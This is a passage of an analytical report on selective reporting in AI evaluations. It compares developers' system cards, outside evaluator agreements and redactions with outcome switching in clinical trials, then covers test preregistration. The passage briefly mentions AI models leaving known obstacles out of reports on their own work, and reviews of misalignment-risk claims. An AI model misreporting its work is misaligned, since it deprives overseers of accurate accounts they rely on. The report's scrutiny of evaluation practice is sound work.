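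The companies' right to withhold scores gave them an advantage, even though they did not run the website and the voters had no stake in the result. In medicine, this would resemble running ten small trials and publishing only the best.

### Money and access

Outside evaluators also have interests. A firm that sells software for detecting hallucinations benefits if customers think hallucinations are common, while a firm that advises companies on adopting AI benefits if customers think they are uncommon. Evaluators of unreleased models also depend on the developer for access.

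According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but an assessor who wants another contract may still be reluctant to displease it.

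METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded mainly by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. However, the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free use of their models.

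Anthropic has chosen two very different evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and METR. In September 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The post also lists independence among the requirements for an evaluator, which should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

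Paying the evaluator conflicts somewhat with requiring it to be financially independent, although a firm as large as Accenture may not depend much on one client. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in having them trust the technology.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce takes no payment but that OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff it sends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and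 Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

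The embedded teams at OpenAI will initially study alignment and safeguards, so they are unlikely to check its hallucination rates.

### Who may redact or delay

The agreements give developers different powers over what outsiders publish:

| Arrangement | Can the developer block publication? | Can it remove material? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside assessors, 2025 terms | Yes, it must approve publications | Yes, if confidential |
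| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | Yes, by veto | Yes, any part |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Yes, if sensitive and non-public |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | No, but it can request a delay | Yes, if confidential |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators have the stronger right to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

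Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI employees can use, but it may not publish results about such models. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

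These rights matter because an evaluator can agree with a company's conclusion but reject its reasoning. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

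A reader who learned only that METR agreed would not know why the risk is low, which affects whether it will stay low. Good safeguards may keep it low for the next model too, but if the risk is low because the model's capability is limited, each improvement in the model weakens the case that it is safe.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic let such a critical review appear, which suggests that it did not use its veto to protect its image, at least in this case. A veto is still a weakness because readers don't see the reviews it blocks.

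For its next assessment, METR had better access but faced heavier redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

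The assessment also revealed an example of favourable wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" and "roughly two" both describe that figure accurately, though the first sounds more reassuring. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

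A similar gap appeared over Anthropic's warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that it broadly accepted METR's conclusions. He declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was too commercially sensitive, and acknowledged that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. A drug company seeking approval in the United States also has trade secrets, but it must still give the regulator the patient data.

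## Changing the outcomes after the plan was fixed

Outcome switching means dropping, adding or promoting outcomes after fixing the plan, without saying so. Suppose a company tests a drug to prevent heart attacks, and its plan names heart attacks within three years as the primary outcome. The drug makes no difference to heart attacks, but the patients who took it spend fewer days in hospital. The company switches outcomes if its published article reports hospital days as the main result and doesn't mention that it had planned to judge the drug by heart attacks.

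The company could have published the same data without misleading anyone. It could have reported that the drug did not prevent heart attacks, and added that an unplanned analysis, labelled as exploratory, found fewer hospital days. Readers would then have known that the finding about hospital days needed another trial.

Researchers may also change the plan openly, which is called a declared amendment. If heart attacks are rarer than expected, they might extend the follow-up from three years to five and explain this in the article. Such a change is safest while nobody knows which group is doing better, because the researchers can't pick the length of follow-up that makes the drug look best.

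When a trial goes unpublished, by contrast, readers get no result at all, and they learn that it took place only if they find it in a registry or a regulator's files.

### Ten outcomes or twenty

With twenty independent outcomes, a useless drug has about a 64% chance of at least one false success. Even with ten, the chance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Outcomes in a real trial overlap. For example, someone who has a heart attack will also spend days in hospital. The true chance is therefore usually lower than this, but still above the 5% for a single outcome.

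Readers can correct for the problem if they know how many outcomes the researchers measured. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes. With twenty outcomes, each one has to meet a threshold of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false success falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%. But readers who know about only one of the twenty outcomes have no reason to make this correction.

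AI developers often report that a new model did better than the old one, without a significance test. A few outcomes are then enough to make an apparent improvement likely by chance. If the two models are equally good, the new one has a 50% chance of doing better on any one test. With three independent tests, the chance that it does better on at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

### The COMPare audit

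In October 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at the University of Oxford began checking every randomised trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

For each trial, the COMPare team looked for a protocol written before the trial began. If they couldn't find one, they used the registry entry from before the start. They listed the planned outcomes and searched for each of them in the article and its online appendices. If the article declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported. Medical students did the first check, and at least one of three senior academics then reviewed it. The team reported that finding and assessing the documents took one to seven hours per trial.

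The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response* reports that 301 planned outcomes were missing and that researchers had added 357 new ones without disclosing it. In ASTRAL-1, a trial of a hepatitis C treatment, one planned primary outcome was how many patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects. The article presented it as a secondary outcome. The article on a trial of the kidney cancer drug cabozantinib reported four of the ten planned outcomes, disclosed that two others were missing, and did not mention the remaining four. The six missing outcomes included patients' anxiety and depression at six months.

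The figure of 58 out of 67 says little about how many trials misled their readers, because one undeclared secondary outcome was enough to put a trial on the list. The journals also differed a great deal:

| Journal | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Added outcomes labelled as new |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM | 97% (31 of 32) | 3% (2 of 65) |
| JAMA | 82% | 39% |
| Annals | 44% | 6% |

Only 3 of the 23 *NEJM* trials had no discrepancies, but almost every article reported the primary outcome as planned. The discrepancies in *Annals* were much more serious because more than half of the primary outcomes were reported incorrectly or not at all.

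The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials to correct the record. In its final results, published in 2019, the team reported that journals had published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. *The BMJ* responded best. Goldacre wrote in *Nature* that it corrected one article within days. *The Lancet* published 15 of 20 letters, mostly with replies from the trials' researchers, but made no comment of its own. *JAMA* told the team that it would not ordinarily consider letters that only pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes or differences from the registry.

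NEJM published none of the 20 letters it received. The first concerned a trial of nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, for preventing skin cancer. The trial's article reported four of ten planned secondary outcomes. Dan Longo, a deputy editor, replied that the journal had little space for letters and had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, the reporting checklist. He later added that articles had no room for every secondary outcome, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry. Three deputy editors then sent four identical replies to further letters, saying they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies".

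Lack of space is a weak excuse, because 16 of the NEJM articles included 65 unplanned outcomes. Readers could check for themselves, as Longo said, but few doctors will spend several hours doing so before they read an article.

### The editors' objections

The editors of *Annals* made the fullest case against the audit. They wrote that, in their long experience, planned outcomes and methods can turn out to be poor or wrong. They said planning ahead is important, but "it is not an altar at which to worship". In their view, the COMPare team assumed that researchers can design a trial perfectly at the outset and that any later change is a sign of bad science.

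The editors also considered registries a poor standard for judging an article. Entries can be vague, incomplete or out of date, and registry staff don't routinely check that they match the protocol. The editors therefore relied mainly on protocols. They said they asked authors to label any additions as unplanned. After reviewing the documents for one disputed trial, they saw nothing that would justify a correction or a change in how readers should interpret the trial.

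Vague registry entries make an audit harder. Goldacre gives the example of "cardiovascular health", which researchers could measure in many ways. If an entry lists only that, an auditor cannot tell whether an article about blood pressure has switched outcomes. The COMPare team replied that the vagueness is itself a problem, because it lets researchers choose the measure after seeing the data, and that researchers should disclose it in the article. The team had used registries only as a last resort. For one *Annals* trial, they found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

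The two sides disagreed less about the main charge than the tone of their letters suggests. The COMPare team accepted changes as long as authors declared them in the article, which CONSORT also requires. In a comment on the Retraction Watch interview, a researcher with 20 years' experience of trials objected that people who spend seven years on a publicly funded trial should keep looking for unexpected results and publish them. Goldacre replied that they should, as long as they label those results. The *Annals* editors said they already asked for such labels, but authors had labelled only 6% of the outcomes they added.

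The editors may still be right that most of the changes did not matter. The COMPare team accept that misreporting probably does not alter the overall finding in every case, and a count of undeclared changes doesn't show how many favoured the treatment. But readers cannot tell harmless changes from harmful ones, and if journals tolerate both, a researcher who wants to mislead is harder to spot.

### Published trials and the regulator's files

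In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues measured how much selective reporting can change the evidence doctors see. They obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the agency its plan and its results, so the reviewers can judge each trial by the outcome the company originally chose. Turner and colleagues then looked for the same trials in journals.

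| The regulator's verdict | Trials | Published, in agreement with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

According to the regulator, 51% of the trials were positive, but in the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) seemed positive. On average, the drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the regulator's files.

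In a 2022 update, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The regulator considered 15 of them positive, and companies published all 15. Of the other 15, companies published seven accurately, published two as if they were positive, and left six unpublished. Reporting had clearly improved, but 17 of the 24 published trials (71%) still seemed positive, compared with half of all the trials.

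In both periods, more unfavourable trials went unpublished than were published in a misleading form. An audit like COMPare, which starts from published articles, would not find the unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues could find them because the regulator had a file on every trial.

### Hallucination tests in OpenAI's cards

No regulator has such a file on hallucination tests, and OpenAI does not register its test plans as drug companies do. The nearest substitute is the previous system card, which shows what the company chose to measure last time. The table applies the COMPare method to six of OpenAI's cards, from the one for o3 and o4-mini to the one for GPT-6 Astra. A change is "explained" if OpenAI gives a reason for it in the newer card's hallucination section, "declared" if OpenAI only mentions it there, and "silent" if it does neither. OpenAI may still have announced a "silent"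 change in the card for a model that came between the two being compared.

| Card | Prompts | Rates | Changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | SimpleQA; PersonQA (questions about people) | Accuracy; hallucination rate | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Typical ChatGPT requests; LongFact; FActScore; SimpleQA | For ChatGPT requests: claim-level; response-level, major errors only | PersonQA dropped: silent |
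| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Factuality-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | Claim-level; response-level, any error | Harder prompts: explained. Three older tests and the word "major" dropped: silent |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | User-flagged | Response-level, any error; repeats of the flagged error | Two prompt sets and claim-level rate dropped, repeats added: silent |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Factuality-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | Claim-level; response-level, any error | Prompt sets and claim-level rate restored, repeats dropped: silent |
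| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | User-flagged | Response-level, any error; repeats of the flagged error | Same changes as in July: silent |

Someone who compared only the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra might suspect outcome switching. Between May and September, OpenAI seems to have dropped the claim-level rate and two of its three prompt sets, including the one it called primary, just before its biggest launch of the year.

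The cards in between suggest a more innocent explanation. OpenAI seems to have had two series of cards, with a fuller hallucination section for its everyday ChatGPT models than for its flagship models. In July, it had already tested GPT-5.6, the previous flagship, on user-flagged conversations alone. It used the same two measures for Astra, so the hallucination outcomes had not changed between the two flagships. The August document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers the new versions that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and it has all three prompt sets again.

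OpenAI doesn't explain this difference in any of the hallucination sections, so readers can easily compare the wrong cards. The two GPT-5.6 cards, for example, seem to conflict because they cover different versions of a model, both called GPT-5.6 Sol, and compare them with different models. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5. In August, it reported that a newer version of Sol, at its lowest reasoning setting, had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, a different model from GPT-5.5, on all three prompt sets.

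OpenAI may now be using the shorter version more widely. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from early October, lists only one hallucination test in its contents, the one on user-flagged conversations. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also lists only that test in its contents. If the October update is for everyday ChatGPT models, as the August one was, OpenAI has dropped its primary prompt set for those models too.

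Hallucination is also missing from the results that OpenAI puts first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the seven opening points of the November card, which cover topics such as cybersecurity, jailbreaks and monitoring. None is about factual errors, and neither were any of the seven for GPT-6 Astra. The November list does include unfavourable results, such as the finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

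### What a dropped test can show

A dropped test is not proof of outcome switching, because an earlier system card doesn't commit the developer to reporting the same tests in the next one. OpenAI may not have run the test again, or it may have found a better one. For example, dropping PersonQA removed an embarrassing comparison, since OpenAI had reported that o3 answered 33% of its questions wrongly, compared with 16% for the older o1. But PersonQA consists of short questions about people, and the ChatGPT requests that OpenAI used for GPT-5 are much closer to what users ask. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether OpenAI dropped PersonQA to avoid the comparison or to use a more realistic test.

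Comparing cards can also miss real switching. Suppose a developer tries five new hallucination tests and its model improves on two. If the developer publishes only those two, no earlier card will list the other three, and the new card will look more thorough than the last. COMPare could have caught the same omission in a trial if the researchers had listed all five outcomes before they began.

Readers can also partly follow which measures Anthropic and Google have kept or changed. Anthropic reported a net score for Claude Mythos 5.1 on factual questions even though it was slightly lower than its predecessor's. A company that picked its outcomes by their results would probably have left that score out. In 2025, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA and on FACTS Grounding, which requires answers based on a supplied text. For Gemini 3 Pro later that year, it used SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up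 selection of the same questions, and a broader set of FACTS tests. Readers could see the change from the new names, and they could still compare the two models because Google also ran the older one on the new tests.

### Saturated tests

OpenAI most often says it dropped a test because the test was saturated, meaning that nearly every model now gets close to a perfect score. In August, the four models OpenAI listed for an older prompt-injection test all scored between 99.8% and 100%, so the test could no longer show which of them was safer. A month later, OpenAI said in the Astra card that it had dropped this test and a similar one because recent models had saturated them. In COMPare's terms, OpenAI declared and explained this change.

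OpenAI has explained several other changes in the same way. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, it said that it had merged its "harassment" test into "hate" because the two overlapped, and that "gore" was only a new name for its old "violence" test. It also said that it had begun adjusting its health scores for answer length and had recalculated older models' scores. Such explanations usually need only a sentence or two, so OpenAI's failure to explain the changes in the hallucination sections is harder to excuse.

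Saturation would not explain the changes in those sections anyway, because error rates of 33% on PersonQA and 40% on SimpleQA leave plenty of room for improvement.

A developer can also keep reporting a saturated test with little effort. OpenAI thinks that scores on HealthBench, its main health test, are close to the highest that models can reach, and it recommends a newer version for measuring progress. It still published Astra's scores on all four versions "for completeness". On one of them, the five models in the table scored between 95.1 and 95.6, too close together to show which is best. But if a future model scored 85, readers would see that something had gone wrong.

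### Scores from different cards

OpenAI also warns readers that they should generally not compare scores from different cards, because "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time". The warning accompanies its tests of disallowed content, and two of its own tables show how necessary it is. These are the shares of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules in conversations about hate:

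| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 90.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 82.7% | 100% |

In May, the newer model seemed worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. In August, neither model made any errors. A change in the models probably doesn't explain this, since OpenAI lists the later updates of GPT-5.5 Instant in separate columns. The test or the grader must have changed a good deal, but readers can't learn which from the general warning. By contrast, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 on HealthBench Professional in both cards.

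OpenAI's remedy is to rerun older models and print their new scores beside the new model's. This makes the comparison within each card fairer, as when a trial gives both drugs to similar patients in the same year. But only OpenAI can rerun its private tests, so outsiders cannot track a model's progress across cards.

A developer can also announce in advance that it will change a test whose results are unfavourable. On a test of jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI published this result but called it "directional rather than definitive", and said it expected the comparison to change as it improved both the test and the model. That may be reasonable for a new test with a grader that attackers can fool. But if the next model scores higher, readers won't know how much of the gain came from the model rather than from changes to the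 test. OpenAI could show this by running the new model on both versions of the test.

### Change logs

A change log is a dated list of the edits to a document, and it can disclose changes that would otherwise go unannounced. OpenAI's log for the Astra card has entries for 9, 22 and 29 September. None concerns hallucinations, but they show how much information a log can preserve or lose.

On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It left the original results in the main part of the card and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers can see both. On the same day, it corrected the health scores from the misconfigured test. It gave the reason in the log but not the old scores, so readers of the current card can't tell how large the error was. On 9 September, OpenAI had removed a chart from a section about models that reason about how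 they will be graded, stating that this was "to reduce confusion". It declared this change too, but didn't describe in the log what the chart showed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log.

The launch post for Astra had no such record when its scores changed in September, and Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from copies saved by an internet archive. OpenAI first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and had it working again by about 5 p.m. The company first blamed a software bug and then an internet outage. It later said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. By then, several scores had changed, including the hallucination rates. These are the scores on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test:

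| Model | First version | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Astra's lead over its main rival went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15, although its own score never changed.

OpenAI told Forlini it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. The usual variation of a few percentage points could explain small changes, such as one of Astra's coding scores rising from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it does not explain a fall of almost ten points for Fable 5.1. Forlini notes that scores for other companies' models usually come from published leaderboards rather than OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI probably replaced one published figure with another.

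OpenAI reported the same tests throughout and changed only the values, so none of this was outcome switching in the strict sense. Not every change favoured Astra. The scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional rose by between one and two points, and OpenAI restored Astra's higher hallucination rate the next day. A company choosing only the most flattering numbers would have had no reason to make either change.

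Still, readers had good reason to ask. Developers can rerun a test under different conditions until they like the score, which people in the industry call "benchmaxxing". In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had inflated Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the public one. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the results had been "fudged".

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the late changes to Astra's scores did not surprise him, because the model version, the settings and the grader are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like it to become the norm for companies to report what they changed in the test when they revise a score.

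## Registering the test plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated test plan before anyone knows the results. Readers can then compare the finished report with the plan and see what the researchers changed. Readers of system cards can only compare them with earlier cards and archived web pages, which were not written as test plans.

### What a plan fixes

A good plan states the question, the primary outcome, the sample, the analysis and the stopping rule, which determines when the researchers stop collecting data. The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose researchers test a useless drug, check the results after every 1,000 patients and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant. If they check up to five times, their chance of a false success is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check. An AI tester makes the same mistake by rerunning a benchmark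 until the new model wins.

The plan must also specify the scoring in detail. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest when the same questions were open-ended. If a developer planned only to "measure sycophancy", it could choose between the two formats afterwards.

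Even a detailed plan doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives the example of predicting how often people will re-post something on social media. A model can predict whether a post will get at least ten re-posts with almost 100% accuracy, because few posts get that many, but a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could register either test. Similarly, a developer could register a hallucination test with very easy questions, follow the plan exactly and publish a tiny error rate.

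### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Large American heart trials reported far fewer successes once researchers had to name their primary outcome in a registry. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

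The trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration mattered. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their original primary outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate of the earlier trials.

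Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Researchers used placebos about as often in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against stronger alternatives. Nearly all the later trials had some industry support, which should have made favourable results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less benefit to add, and the institute was more closely involved in running the later trials. Because registration status changed for every trial at the same point, Kaplan and Irvin could not separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000, and they acknowledge that their design does not allow causal inference.

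Another reason for doubt is that, according to their tables, twelve of the later trials first received funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry, so the researchers can hardly have registered them at the outset. Registering midway could still have restrained the researchers, but only if they had not yet seen the results.

Psychology has a stricter format, the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides before the results are known whether to publish the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

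However, nobody assigned these studies to a format at random, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt or to repeat experiments they suspect were flukes. The format also combines a plan with a journal's promise to publish whatever the result, and the promise may matter more. If journals rejected most failed studies, nearly all published papers would report successes even if every researcher had followed a plan. The evidence for preregistration alone is weaker. When researchers matched preregistered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones, about two thirds of the results were positive in both groups.

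A developer that registers a hallucination test should therefore also promise to publish the result, whatever it is. Someone then has to compare the card with the plan, because most of the medical trials that COMPare checked had undeclared changes even though they had protocols and registry entries.

### PREP-Eval

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general procedure for planning, registering and reporting AI tests. They complain that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give very little information about why those benchmarks were chosen, or whether others were tried and left out. However, they think their procedure will be most useful to smaller teams with no established way of testing.

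The procedure has six phases:

1. **Goals:** The testers state the purpose of the test, the system they will examine, what counts as success and how precise the estimates must be.
2. **Design:** They choose a test method, justify it and specify the analysis.
3. **Project plan:** They circulate a plan for comment, then submit it to a repository that records the date and time.
4. **Data collection:** They run a small pilot, fix any problems and then run the full test.
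5. **Analysis:** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how robust the results are.
6. **Conclusions:** They write the report, explain every departure from the plan and add the report to the registration.

In the fifth phase, Carro and colleagues let testers adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data, which gives them more flexibility than a drug trial does. Testers could use this freedom to pick the most flattering analysis, and the only safeguard is that they must document and explain the change. Fixing the main analysis at registration and allowing changes only to the others would give stronger protection.

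### Waiting for the next model

Once a language model has been released, a researcher can try many prompts on it before registering the one that works best. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a safeguard against this for scientists who use language models to label data. The scientist uses current models to choose the prompts, settings and analysis, then registers the plan with a rule for which future models qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, the scientist runs the plan on it.

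Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The researchers took the true share to be zero because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. They counted a result as false if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

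| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results that could be retried on a later model | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Recurred on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| False results among all valid results | 12% | 24% |

A configuration picked at random would have avoided a false result on the diaries 76% of the time (last row), compared with 73% for one tuned on an earlier model. Tuning therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage, which is what the method should achieve. On the reviews, however, a tuned configuration was still about twice as likely as a random one to give a false result.

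Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering their experiment in March 2026 and running it on the next qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven false results from the previous model did not recur. In a simulation with real differences in calories, testing the next model detected them about as often as retesting the same model. The drawback was a short wait, with a median of 10.3 days between registration and the next release.

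Registering a test and then waiting for a new model to run it on depends on the scientist having no control over that model. A developer could train its next model on the test it had registered, so this method suits outside testers better than developers.

### Secret plans with a public date

A tester can prove that a plan existed on a certain date, without revealing it, by publishing its hash. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. When the tester later publishes the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. If the plan is so short that an outsider could guess its wording, the tester should add random text to the file before computing the hash.

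*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), which compares ways of instructing a language model, reports a study with a plan of this kind. The researchers recorded the plan's hash and registered the plan on 3 November 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. They embargoed it until July 2027 but lifted the embargo when they posted the paper. The plan allowed one change of graphics card, which they made. Under the plan, any recorded deviation would also downgrade all the study's claims to "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, and the researchers downgraded all the claims.

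A developer could still publish the hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that turned out well. Registries can limit this by requiring every plan to become public eventually, as the Open Science Framework does.

### Official guidance and adoption

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, and took comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers the process from choosing objectives to reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, testers following the draft would first document what they will measure and how they will use the results. The draft compares this with preregistration in science. Outsiders benefit only if they can check when the document was written.

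The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on the draft, also wants testers to define in advance what they are measuring, partly because this limits the claims they can make later. The network lets them refine prompts and grading criteria between runs, but they should document each change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

Few testers seem to register their plans. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to a preregistration in their database of 635 benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks had one. Some testers may still have made plans, since the database draws mostly on published sources and would miss a plan that those sources didn't link to. The field also applies to the benchmark as a whole, whereas a tester would normally register a plan for a particular run on a particular model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also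 describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

### The case for registering system-card tests

The argument that developers should register the main tests in their system cards has five premises:

1. Developers can run and score a test in many reasonable ways, and can cheaply try several.
2. If they choose among these after seeing the results, the model will tend to look better than it is.
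3. Readers cannot tell from the finished card whether this happened.
4. A dated public plan would help them tell.
5. This benefit is worth the cost.

Earlier examples, such as the two scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol at different reasoning levels, suggest that developers have many choices. The bias doesn't require dishonesty. Hullman and colleagues gave six doctoral students in machine learning a prediction task and a registration form, then asked what they would have done if their model had scored badly. Although the researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration, three students described steps, such as adjusting the model and running it on the test data again, that could have made the score misleading unless they reported them fully.

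Most of the disagreement is likely to be about whether a plan would really expose the problem, and at what cost.

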